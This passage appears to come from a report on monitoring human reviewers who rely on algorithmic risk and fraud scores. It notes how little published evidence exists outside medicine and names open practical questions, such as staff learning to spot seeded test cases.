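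Outside medicine, published evidence is harder to find. Ugale argues that US agencies' pilots and audits should cover how examiners use fraud scores. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a random sample of low-risk requests for continuing measurement, but this mainly measures the model rather than the reviewers.

Even researchers who specialise in monitoring can offer little practical experience of monitoring reviewers. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, lists how to measure over-reliance and loss of skill as a question for future studies. The statistics are well understood, but organisations lack published experience with ordinary difficulties, such as how soon staff learn to recognise seeded cases, or how often a blind second reviewer is wrong when the two reviewers disagree.
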